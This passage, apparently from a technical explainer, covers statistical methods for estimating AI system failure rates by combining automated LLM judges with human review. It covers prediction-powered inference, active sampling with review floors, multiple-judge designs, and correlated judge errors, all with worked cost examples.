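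Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another's. The best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 chose the better of two responses, and experts' choices served as the reference. The gain approached two for some of the six models but never reached it. Giving the estimator the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped on MMLU, where the gain slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B.

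These figures are too old to show how well current judges perform, but the theorem itself depends only on how the judge's error rate compares with the system's failure rate. Dorner and colleagues name several ways around the ceiling:

- Judging may be much easier than the task itself. Checking whether a response contains working instructions for a weapon could be such a case.
- Developers may have enough data to train a specialised judge.
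- The evaluated system may be weaker than the judge, as many cheap deployed models are.
- The evaluator may sample some groups of items more heavily than others, since the judge can be better than the evaluated model within a group even if it is worse overall.

The last approach helped little in their own data. They split MMLU into its 57 subjects and compared the corrected estimates with ordinary stratified sampling. The gain stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

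### Why high agreement guarantees little

Evaluators often justify using a judge by how often it agrees with people. As the earlier calculations showed, a judge with high agreement can still have a large bias, and it may not save any human review either. Dorner and colleagues prove that at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, a judge can have no bias and zero correlation with human labels. If 1% of outputs fail and a judge flags 1% of outputs at random, it agrees with human review 98% of the time and reports the right failure rate. But its scores contain no information about which outputs fail, so they can't reduce the number of human labels needed.

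Judges with the same agreement rate can also differ widely in value. The three judges below each agree with human review on 94% of items when the true failure rate is 10%, and each costs a hundredth as much.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Bias | ρ² | Saving, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | −6 points | 0.38 | 27% |
| 85% | 5% | +3 points | 0.51 | 40% |
| 100% | 6.7% | +6 points | 0.58 | 48% |

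The judge in the last row has twice the bias of the judge in the running example but saves more. Bias matters a lot when an evaluator uses the judge alone, but once human labels correct the average, only the judge's correlation with those labels matters.

Two people can also agree on most labels when their labels are only moderately correlated. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had two people label 1,050 responses as harmful or harmless. They agreed on 92.6%, but one marked 161 responses as harmful and the other only 103. These figures imply a ρ² of about 0.47, so using one annotator as a free judge for the other would not quite double the value of each label.

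*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps with recent models. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. A judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well, because GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly.

Choi and colleagues correct the judge in a different way. People label some correct and some incorrect answers to measure the judge's two error rates, and the evaluator then solves for the true rate:

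θ = (judge's reported rate − f)/(s − f).

Even with free automated judging, this method needed fewer human labels than human review alone for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images. At October 2026 judging prices, the method saved money for those six pairs only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair.

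Part of this poor result comes from the method, which uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the failure rate directly. With the judge and prices of the running example, this method would cost about 22% more than human review alone, even if finding failures to label cost nothing, while the tuned split saves 40%. The judges in the 50 unsuccessful pairs might therefore still be useful with a tuned weight. An evaluator who has a random paired sample should use the tuned estimator.

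### When failures are rare

The squared correlation depends on the failure rate as well as on the judge. For pass-or-fail scores it is

ρ² = (s − f)² × θ(1 − θ) / [q(1 − q)],

where q is the share of outputs that the judge flags. As failures become rarer, θ shrinks towards zero, but q cannot fall below the false positive rate. False alarms come to dominate the flags, and a flag says less and less about whether an output really failed. The table follows the judge from the running example as the failure rate changes.

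| Failure rate | Flags that are real failures | ρ² | Best share for human review | Saving, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 0.65 | 7% | 55% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.51 | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 47% | 0.37 | 13% | 27% |
| 3% | 34% | 0.27 | 16% | 18% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.12 | 28% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01 | 100%, without the judge | none |

At a failure rate of 1%, the judge makes about five mistakes for every real failure. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point without the judge takes 396 human labels and costs $1,980. The tuned split saves only about $100. Below a failure rate of about 0.3%, the judge isn't worth its price of five cents.

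Many safety tests have failure rates in the lower part of this table. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* covers 42,000 prompt-response pairs. The Gemma models had the highest average rate of harmful responses of any model family in the paper, at 5.55%. At that rate, the judge in the running example would save 29%.

The weight λ matters more when failures are rare. At a 1% failure rate, the best weight is 0.14. The best untuned design at a 10% rate uses λ = 1 and sends 14% of items to people. Keeping that design at a 1% rate would cost nearly five times as much as human review alone for the same precision. The formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues would prevent this. At a 1% rate, D is 0.051, far above the human variance of 0.0099, so the formula sends every item to people. But an evaluator who reused the old design on a safer system without a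 new pilot would not notice the problem in advance.

A better judge can restore the saving, but only if developers reduce its false positive rate. At a 1% failure rate, raising the sensitivity from 85% to 100% increases the saving from 5% to 8%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%, with sensitivity left at 85%, increases the saving from 5% to 43%. The MLCommons developers instead tuned their judge to miss few failures. With the error rates they measured, ρ² would be only 0.08 even at a 10% failure rate, and a judge whose labels cost a hundredth as much as human labels would save about 2%.

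## Choosing which items people review

A fixed rate of human review doesn't account for a judge making more mistakes on some items than on others. In the running example, 35% of the outputs the judge flags are false alarms, but only 1.7% of the outputs it passes are failures. A reviewer is therefore far more likely to correct the judge on a flagged output than on a passed one, so an annotation policy can give flagged outputs a higher probability of review.

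### Weighting the corrections

If people review some items more often than others, a plain average of their corrections leans towards the items they review most. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, remove this bias by dividing each correction by the item's probability of review:

estimate = average over all T items of [G + (H − G) × ξ/π].

Here π is the item's probability of review, and ξ is 1 if people review it and 0 if they don't. An item with a probability of 0.2 has a one in five chance of review, and if people review it, its correction counts five times. On average, each item therefore contributes exactly its own correction. This makes the estimate unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as every item's probability is above zero and the evaluator knows it.

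*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method when all the judges' signals point the wrong way on the same 8% of items. The method's intervals remained valid because their validity depends on the randomised human audits, not on the judges' accuracy.

The policy does affect how noisy the estimate is. Let u be the judge's expected squared error, (H − G)², on a given kind of item, and let E( ) stand for an average over all items. Then

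variance = [Var(H) − E(u) + E(u/π)]/T.

Only the last term depends on which items people review. Raising an item's probability by a small amount δ costs c_h × δ and reduces that term by δ × u/π². If u/π² is larger for one item than for another, the evaluator can gain by moving some review from the second to the first. At the best policy it is equal for all items, so

π = γ√u,

where γ is the same for every item. People should review items in proportion to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. If the judge's squared error is four times as large on one kind of item as on another, people should review that kind twice as often.

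For pass-or-fail scores, the judge's verdict works best after calibration, which replaces it with the probability of failure it implies. In the running example, G becomes 0.654 for a flagged output and 0.017 for a passed one. The expected squared error is then G(1 − G), and its square root is 0.48 for flagged outputs and 0.13 for passed ones. People should therefore review flagged outputs at 3.7 times the rate of passed ones.

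With the best γ, and as long as no probability exceeds 1, the total error is

error × B = (√c_h × E(√u) + √[c_g(Var(H) − E(u))])².

The formula for the best fixed rate is the same, except that √E(u) replaces E(√u). The squares of these two quantities differ by the variance of √u, so the gain comes entirely from variation in the judge's error across items and is zero when the judge is equally unreliable on all of them.

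In the running example, the best policy sends 22% of flagged outputs and 6% of passed outputs to people. Estimating the failure rate with a typical error of one percentage point then takes about 4,210 judge scores and 344 human labels, and costs $1,930. Choosing the items raises the saving from 40% with the tuned fixed rate to 57%.

### The cost-optimal policy

The rule π = γ√u can produce probabilities above 1 for the items where the judge is worst. Proposition 2 of Angelopoulos and colleagues deals with this by adding a clipping threshold, τ:

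- If √u is at most τ, people review the item with probability γ√u.
- If √u is above τ, people always review it.

For a given threshold, γ is the smaller of 1/τ and

√[(c_g/c_h + P(u > τ²)) / (Var(H) − E(u; u ≤ τ²))].

P(u > τ²) is the share of items above the threshold, and E(u; u ≤ τ²) is the average of u with those items counted as zero. If the denominator is zero or negative, γ is 1/τ. No formula gives the best threshold, so the evaluator tries a range of values and keeps the one with the smallest product of cost and variance per item:

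(c_h × E(π) + c_g) × (Var(H) + E[u(1/π − 1)]).

Zrnic and Candès take the number of judged items and the number of human labels as given. Proposition 2 also gives the best ratio between them, based on the price of each. As the judge's price falls towards zero, the best share of items for human review can also fall towards zero, because the evaluator can keep adding judged items. If u is the same for every item, the policy reduces to reviewing items at the best fixed rate.

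### How the policy performed in experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues first tested the policy on simulated data, where they knew u exactly. In one simulation, the reference scores followed a normal distribution, and the researchers controlled how much the judge's squared error varied from item to item. The active policy did much better than the best fixed rate when the error varied a lot, but no better when it barely varied. Neither approach helped when the judge's average squared error was large compared with the variance of the reference scores.

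Pass-or-fail scores leave less room for improvement. If a judge is wrong on a share e of items, the variance of u cannot exceed e(1 − e), so u cannot vary much when the judge is accurate. The lowest possible error, relative to using the reference alone at the same budget, is roughly e. But in this simulation the active policy could also help when the judge was too inaccurate for a fixed rate to be worthwhile, if the judge's mistakes were concentrated in identifiable items.

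The tests on real data estimated u with a less certain measure, G(1 − G). One task was to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The cheap judge was Gemma 3 4B, a small model trained to predict the expensive labels. The expensive or "strong" rater was also a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each reference label was the majority verdict of ten of its evaluations. The results therefore show how well a small model can stand in for a larger one, but provide little evidence about human review.

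The researchers set the policy's parameters in two ways, the first of which was to transfer them from comparisons between other models. With these parameters, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone would need to reach a typical error of 0.05 in the win rate. It needed about 50% on a second version of the data, which kept only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain. The active policy's advantage over the fixed rate was much larger on this easy/hard split, as the theory predicts.

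The second way was a burn-in, in which the strong rater labelled the first 200 items. The policies still beat the strong rater alone, but by less, partly because an error of 0.05 is a modest target. A win rate has a variance of at most 0.25, so 100 strong labels are enough to reach that error, and the 200 burn-in labels already give a smaller one. The 40% and 50% figures therefore apply only to evaluators who already have labels from a closely related test.

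The test on Attributed Question Answering (AQA), which measures whether a system's answer is correct and supported by the document it cites, used human labels as the reference. On both AQA and the full Chatbot Arena data, the active policy beat human review alone but was only slightly better than the fixed rate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also ran an oracle policy, which used the judge's actual error on every item. It often did far better than the estimated policy, which they take as a reason to work on better uncertainty estimates. But no real method could close the whole gap, because knowing the judge's score and its exact error means knowing the reference label. On Seahorse, a set of human ratings of summaries, even the oracle gained little, because the judge was poor on every kind of item.

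### A system that fails 1% of the time

Choosing which items people review can help most when failures are rare, where a fixed review rate does worst. At a 1% failure rate, a fixed review rate would make each human label worth only 1.13 human labels collected without a judge, even if the running example's judge were free. The table shows the best policy when judge labels cost almost nothing.

| | Flagged outputs | Passed outputs |
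|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Share that are real failures | 14.7% | 0.16% |
| Square root of expected squared error | 0.354 | 0.040 |
| Relative rate of human review | 8.9 | 1 |
| Share of all human reviews | 35% | 65% |

People should review flagged outputs at almost nine times the rate of passed ones. About 65% of their reviews still go to passed outputs, because there are 16 times as many of them. At these rates, each human label is worth about 2.9 labels without a judge. This exceeds the factor-two limit for a judge this inaccurate, because that limit applies only when every item is equally likely to be reviewed.

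Calibration matters a lot because 85% of the outputs the automated judge flags are false alarms, and a raw verdict of 1 needs a large correction for each one. If people can review only a small share of the outputs, using raw verdicts of 0 and 1 without a tuned weight reduces the gain from 2.9 to 1.2.

At the running example's prices, flagged outputs fall above the clipping threshold, so the best policy is to review all of them and 11% of the passed outputs. Estimating the failure rate to within half a percentage point then takes 864 judge scores and 142 human labels. This costs about $755, compared with $1,980 for human review alone.

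The saving holds for average squared error, but a single evaluation of this size can be misleading. In about six out of seven evaluations, reviewers would find no missed failures among the roughly 92 passed outputs they check. In those evaluations, the estimate averages 0.85% instead of 1%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 points instead of the true 0.5. In the rest, finding one missed failure raises the estimate by a percentage point.

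*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) suggests having at least 50 human labels in each group of items before relying on the usual intervals. This design meets that rule but still gives a poor interval, because when failures are rare, the interval's quality depends on how many failures people find.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

These gains all depend on the evaluator knowing where the judge makes mistakes. If the judge is confident but wrong on some items, the policy sends few of them to people. The estimate remains unbiased, but its variance can become very large.

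If an item has a 0.1% chance of human review and is reviewed, any correction to its automated judgment gets a weight of 1,000. In a set of 4,000 items, correcting one such missed failure would raise the estimated failure rate by 25 percentage points. Most evaluations would include no such correction, so their estimates would be too low and their confidence intervals too narrow.

Overestimating the judge's error on some items wastes some human labels on them, but underestimating it risks giving those items huge weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, using the wrong review probabilities adds no more to the variance per item than the average increase in 1/π, where π is an item's probability of human review. That average increase can grow without limit as the probabilities approach zero.

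Suppose that, in the 1% example, the judge's stated confidence implies that only one passed output in 80,000 is a failure, when about one in 630 actually is. The policy would then review flagged outputs at 100 times the rate of passed ones, instead of nine times. Even if judging were free, the evaluation would need about 7% more human labels than one without a judge.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found this problem in real data. They sorted the answers of each of 19 AQA systems into ten bins by automatic score and used 250 human labels per system. They compared dividing the labels in proportion to bin size with giving more labels to bins where the scores implied more uncertainty. The second method reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%.

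For one system, however, the uncertainty rule increased the error by 71.7%. The scores in that system's top bin were close to 1, but people found only 77% of the answers supported. The rule cut the bin's labels from 25 to five. To imitate overconfidence, Liu and colleagues also made the judges' probabilities more extreme across the AQA systems and several sets of human preferences. This increased the error in 26 of 27 cases, while making the probabilities less extreme reduced it in 20.

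If people review only flagged items, passed items have no chance of being reviewed, and no weighting can correct for that. In the 1% example, such a review would find a failure rate of 0.85%, but it would find the same rate if the true figure were 1.7% and the judge caught only half of all failures. The reviewers' labels would look much the same in both cases, so the evaluator could not tell which was true. At least one published audit of a safety judge labelled only flagged items and has this problem.

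### A minimum probability for every item

The remedy is to set a floor on every item's probability of review. Zrnic and Candès do this by mixing the active policy with a uniform one:

π = (1 − m) × (active probability) + m × (uniform probability).

Both policies use the same number of human labels on average, so the mixture does too. Each item's probability of review is at least m times the uniform rate, so its weight is at most 1/m times the uniform weight. When they update the policy as labels come in, they use m = 0.5 by default, which limits the part of the variance that comes from E(u/π) to twice its value under uniform sampling.

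The next table shows the effect of the floor in the 1% example when judging is nearly free. Each figure is the number of human labels needed without a judge to match one human label used with a judge. In the last column, the evaluator trusts the overconfident judge described above.

| Share of review spread evenly (m) | Correct uncertainty | Overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
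| 20% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the evaluator's uncertainty estimates are correct, spreading 20% of review evenly across items (a 20% floor) requires less than 2% more human labels than the best policy, and a 50% floor requires 13% more. If the judge is overconfident, the 20% floor raises the value of each label from 0.9 to 1.9, and the 50% floor raises it to 2.8. The 2.8 is partly luck, because mixing in that much even review happens to bring the review rates close to the best ratio. The small number of extra labels needed when the estimates are correct does not depend on luck, so a floor of 20% to 50% is a sensible default for an evaluator who has not tested the judge's confidence.

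In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use earlier labels or a burn-in to estimate the judge's errors, then choose the mixture of uniform and active sampling with the lowest worst-case variance if those estimates are off by up to a set amount. With a short burn-in, the mixture stays close to uniform sampling. In three text-labelling tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence, ordinary active sampling often gave wide confidence intervals, while the robust version was almost never worse than either uniform or ordinary active sampling.

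These methods select each item for human review separately and at random, so the number of human labels varies from run to run. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the robust method exceeded its planned number of labels in about 48% of runs on AQA. An evaluator with a strict budget should either plan for fewer labels or fix the number for each group of items in advance.

### Sampling within groups of similar items

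In a simpler design, the evaluator sorts items into bins by judge score and sets the number of human labels for each bin in advance, in proportion to the bin's size. The evaluator then averages the human scores, weighting each bin by its size. This requires no pilot or estimate of the judge's errors.

Liu and colleagues found this simple design hard to improve on. With ten bins, even the best linear correction based on the judge's scores would have reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. The robust active method beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 AQA systems, but it beat the simple design for only four. Sorting items by score could therefore provide much of the apparent gain from active sampling.

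Merad and colleagues report a similar result on R-Judge, a safety test of 568 conversations in which experts had marked whether an AI assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. The automated judge overstated the risk rate by 13 points, and its verdicts correlated with the experts' labels at 0.59. Combined with the judge's verdicts, 100 expert labels were as useful as 143 to 157 expert labels alone. Using the judge's stated confidence to choose conversations for expert labelling did no better than dividing the labels among five subject areas, such as finance and programming.

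Neither test involved rare failures, and the experts had marked about half of the R-Judge conversations as risky. When failures are that common, the judge's expected error varies less between groups, so unequal review rates help little. In the 1% example, sampling flagged and passed outputs proportionally makes each human label worth only 1.13 labels, compared with 2.9 at the best rates. An evaluator can therefore start with proportional sampling when failures are common, but should consider unequal rates, with a minimum rate for each group, when failures are rare.

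Online platforms use unequal sampling rates to measure rare violations of their rules. Meta samples views at a higher rate in parts of its services where violations are more common, partly to reduce sampling uncertainty. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that gives riskier content a higher chance of selection and corrects for those chances in the estimate. The system uses its risk score only to choose content, not to label it, so a poor score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

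## Using several automated judges

An evaluator can often choose among several automated judges, such as a small model, a large model, the same model with more time to reason, or a group of models that debate. Suppose we add a second judge to the running example. It costs $0.50 per item, ten times as much as the first, and has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. Its squared correlation with human review is 0.78, compared with 0.51 for the cheap judge. With a tuned split, estimating the failure rate to within one percentage point costs $2,540 with the expensive judge and $2,680 with the cheap one. A design that uses both can cost as little as $2,040.

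### Buying scores in subsets

Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend the single-judge estimator to any number of judges. Their method, MultiPPI, lets the evaluator buy any subset of the available scores for an item. If the two judges in the example make their mistakes independently of each other, the best design buys three subsets, each for different items:

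| Scores bought | Items | Price per item | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review and both judges | 258 | $5.55 | $1,432 |
| Both judges | 808 | $0.55 | $444 |
| Cheap judge only | 3,257 | $0.05 | $163 |

The cheap judge scores all 4,323 items, which gives a precise average for that judge. The items scored by both judges show how the expensive judge's average differs from the cheap judge's, and the items with human labels correct the remaining error.

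For each subset I, the evaluator chooses the number of items n_I and a weight for each score, collected in λ_I. The estimate is

estimate = sum over subsets of (average of λ_I · X_I over the n_I items),

where X_I stands for the scores in the subset. The design has to meet two constraints:

- **Budget:** the sum of n_I × c_I cannot exceed B, where c_I is the price of scoring one item with subset I. This price need not be the sum of the separate prices.
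- **Unbiasedness:** the weights on human scores must add up to 1 across all subsets, and the weights on each judge's scores must add up to 0. A judge that reads three points too high then adds as much to the estimate in one place as it removes in another.

The smallest possible error depends on the prices and on the covariance matrix C, which contains the variance of every score and the covariance of every pair. It is

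error = minimum over affordable n of aᵀ [sum over I of n_I C_I⁻¹]⁻¹ a.

C_I is the part of C that covers subset I, and its inverse is padded with zeros for the scores outside the subset. The vector a marks the target, with a 1 for human review and a 0 for each judge. The sum in brackets is a matrix version of the rule that precision adds across measurements.

With k kinds of score there are up to 2ᵏ − 1 subsets, so trying every combination of counts is impractical. Cowen-Breen and colleagues allow fractional counts, which turns the task into a second-order cone program, a kind of convex problem that standard software solves reliably. The program looks for one number per score, collected in y, and

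maximises aᵀy, subject to y_Iᵀ C_I⁻¹ y_I ≤ c_I for every subset I.

The minimum error is this maximum squared, divided by B. With human review alone, it is c_hVar(H)/B, which matches the earlier formula. Including another judge adds constraints and removes none, so it cannot raise the minimum error as long as the evaluator knows C. The evaluator then rounds the counts down to whole numbers.

For the design in the table, the program's answer simplifies to

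error × B = Var(H) × (√[(1 − R²)c_h] + √[(R² − ρ₁²)c₂] + √[ρ₁²c₁])².

Here c₁ and c₂ are the prices of the cheap and expensive judges, ρ₁² is the share of the variation in human scores that the cheap judge predicts, and R² is the share that the two judges predict in combination, about 0.82. The evaluator pays the cheap judge's price for the variation that judge predicts, the expensive judge's price for the additional variation it predicts, and the human price only for the rest.

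Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that MultiPPI is minimax optimal when C, the covariance matrix of the scores, is known. No estimator within the budget, even a biased or non-linear one, has a smaller worst-case mean squared error across score distributions with that covariance matrix. Another estimator can do better on a particular distribution. The guarantee covers only designs that fix the counts in advance, so it doesn't rule out gains from sending items that are difficult for a judge to human review.

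### How the mix changes with the budget

Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI on three tasks, with 500,000 simulated trials for each setting. In the main tests, every trial began with 250 items that had a reference label and scores from all the judges, and a separate budget paid for further judge scores. At every budget tested, MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error than reference labels alone, the tuned estimator with each single judge, and a version that always bought all the judges' scores together.

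One task was to estimate how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, priced in a ratio of $0.30 to $1.25. Pro's scores correlated no better with human preferences than Flash's, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. MultiPPI relied on Flash at small budgets and spent a growing share on scoring items with both models as the budget rose.

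The second task was to estimate the share of correct solutions, using 500 attempts at olympiad mathematics problems from ProcessBench. The researchers made four judges from Gemini 2.5 Pro by interrupting its reasoning after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words and asking for a verdict each time. A 500-word run also provides the three shorter verdicts at little extra cost. At low budgets, MultiPPI used mostly 125-word verdicts. At high budgets, it used a cascade, in which shorter verdicts helped to correct longer ones. Longer reasoning raised the judge's correlation with the reference labels, which determines the saving, but did not generally reduce the judge's bias.

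In the third task, the system checked biographies of 524 computer scientists against known facts. One to three copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite debated for up to two rounds, and compute was measured as the number of copies times the number of rounds. Adding a copy improved accuracy more than adding a round. The reference verdict was the majority of five verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this task provides no direct evidence about human review.

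Extra reasoning and debate don't always make a better judge. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct. On mathematics, 8 of 13 models were more accurate when they gave a verdict in at most ten tokens than when they reasoned at length, but on general questions 8 of 13 did better with reasoning. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration tested. An evaluator should therefore pilot each setting as a separate judge, with its own price and correlation.

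Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that when the judging budget is small relative to the number of human labels, all of it should go to the subset of judges with the highest squared correlation per dollar. In the running example, that figure is 10.2 for the cheap judge and 1.6 for the expensive one. An evaluator who already has 250 items with all three scores should therefore spend the first $38 of further judging only on cheap scores. After that, the gain from another cheap score has fallen so far that about 71% of each extra dollar should go to the expensive judge.

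### When the covariance matrix is an estimate

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate C from items that have every score. If the estimate is poor, the budget is spent on the wrong mix of scores and MultiPPI uses the wrong weights, which makes the result noisier. A poor estimate doesn't bias the result as long as the labels used to estimate C are separate from those used in the final estimate.

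Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that the added mean squared error is at most

4 × (error with reference labels alone) × (error in C)/γ,

where γ is the smallest eigenvalue of C and the error in C cannot exceed γ/2. The value of γ is close to zero when one score nearly duplicates a combination of the others, so the guarantee is weakest for judges that are very alike. For well-behaved scores, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(k/N), where N is the number of items with all k scores.

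This guarantee is too cautious to help in planning a small pilot. In the running example with two judges, about 18,000 human labels would be needed to bring the typical error in C below γ/2. The experiments are more encouraging. MultiPPI had the lowest error even with ten labelled items, although its 95% intervals then contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Those experiments did not involve rare failures. At a 1% failure rate, 250 labels contain too few failures to show how several judges' mistakes overlap, so one or two judges are a safer choice.

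To save labels, the experiments used the same 250 items both to estimate C and to calculate the final result. This reuse introduces a small bias that more judge scores cannot remove. In the biography task, coverage fell about one percentage point below 95% at the largest budgets, because the intervals kept narrowing while the bias remained. The problem did not appear when the number of labels grew with the budget.

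### Why voting adds less

Many evaluators combine judges by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote, without human labels. On a single item, if k judges' errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the average has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k).

A panel of k judges with pairwise correlation r is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, the same formula as for repeated ratings of one item. At r = 0.5, two judges reduce the variance by 25% compared with one judge, nine by 44%, and an unlimited number by only 50%.

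Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between judges' errors for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the other two. People often disagree about these sentences, but the correlation was even higher, at 0.44, on a preference test with fixed right answers.

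Other studies find the same pattern in different tasks:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
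- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. Among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that if two judges make a given kind of mistake at rates p₁ and p₂, they make it together at a rate of

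p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two judges each miss 15% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Together they miss 6.8% of failures, three times as many as if their misses were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 5.6%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each judge's miss rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%. In tests on 15 models, verdicts on true and false claims were read from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

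Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without human labels by asking two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, both have made a mistake. This check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, but it cannot catch errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Paying for several unchecked judges is hard to justify even when their errors are independent. If the judges are also unbiased, the price-times-variance rule applies to each item, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* proves that a single judge should get the item's whole budget.

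Shared errors do less damage in MultiPPI, because human labels correct them and the cheap judge can still help estimate the expensive judge's average. If the cheap judge in the running example repeats every mistake the expensive one makes, it adds almost nothing to the expensive judge's predictions of human labels, but using both still costs about $2,250, compared with $2,540 for the expensive judge alone.

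### Agreement depends on what the judges assess

One estimate of C may not hold for every part of a safety test. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge GPT-4o mini's responses on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. One set of 300 queries asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and a second set of 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The table shows how well the judges agreed with one another on the English responses. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

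| Criterion | Decisions and regulated advice | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On the safety of regulated advice, the judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time, but only because most called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give such advice. Single judges were also inconsistent across languages. When the researchers translated the same responses into five other languages, Command A's safety verdicts on regulated advice had an alpha of only 0.09 across all six.

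The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Low agreement doesn't make a panel more informative if the judges apply different standards, and a majority vote would reflect the most common standard. An evaluator using MultiPPI can instead estimate weights separately for each hazard category and criterion. A judge that doesn't follow the human standard in one category then gets little weight there, but each category needs its own human labels.

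### Buying from sources with the wrong mix of cases

Evaluators may also have to choose between sources of test cases. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, study sources that charge different prices and contain different mixes of groups. The evaluator knows each source's mix and the target mix q, but learns an individual case's group only after paying for it. If n purchased cases have an overall mix p, they are worth

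n ÷ (sum over groups of q²/p)

cases drawn from the target population. The best purchase maximises this effective sample size within the budget. The evaluator then averages the results within each group and weights the groups by their target shares. Harding and colleagues prove that for large budgets, no other plan and estimator have a smaller worst-case error, up to terms that become negligible.

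In their example, a researcher has $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per person, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2 and has the same share of active patients as the state. The budget would cover 1,000 urban patients, who provide only as much information as a random sample of 346 people from the state, or 500 rural patients, who are equivalent to a random sample of 500. The best plan is to measure 152 urban and 424 rural patients, which is equivalent to a random sample of about 529.

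The method assumes that people in the same group have the same distribution of outcomes at every source. A source's bias then comes only from whom it samples, and reweighting removes that bias. A safety evaluator could combine logged user requests with prompts written by testers in the same way, if the hazard category accounts for the differences between them.

Reweighting cannot correct errors in a judge's verdicts, because they remain even when the sample has the right mix of cases. An evaluation with both the wrong mix and an inaccurate judge needs group weights to correct the mix and a paired sample to correct the judge's errors.

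## Testing many conditions with a choice of noise levels

The methods so far estimate one failure rate. Safety tests often cover a grid of conditions, such as ten topics crossed with ten prompting styles, and the evaluator wants to know which of the 100 combinations have failure rates above some limit. Statisticians call this task level-set estimation. In the running example, estimating a 10% failure rate to within one percentage point by human review alone costs $4,500, so doing this for every condition would cost about $450,000. Much of that precision would be unnecessary, because a condition that fails half the time is clearly above a 10% limit after twenty or thirty labels.

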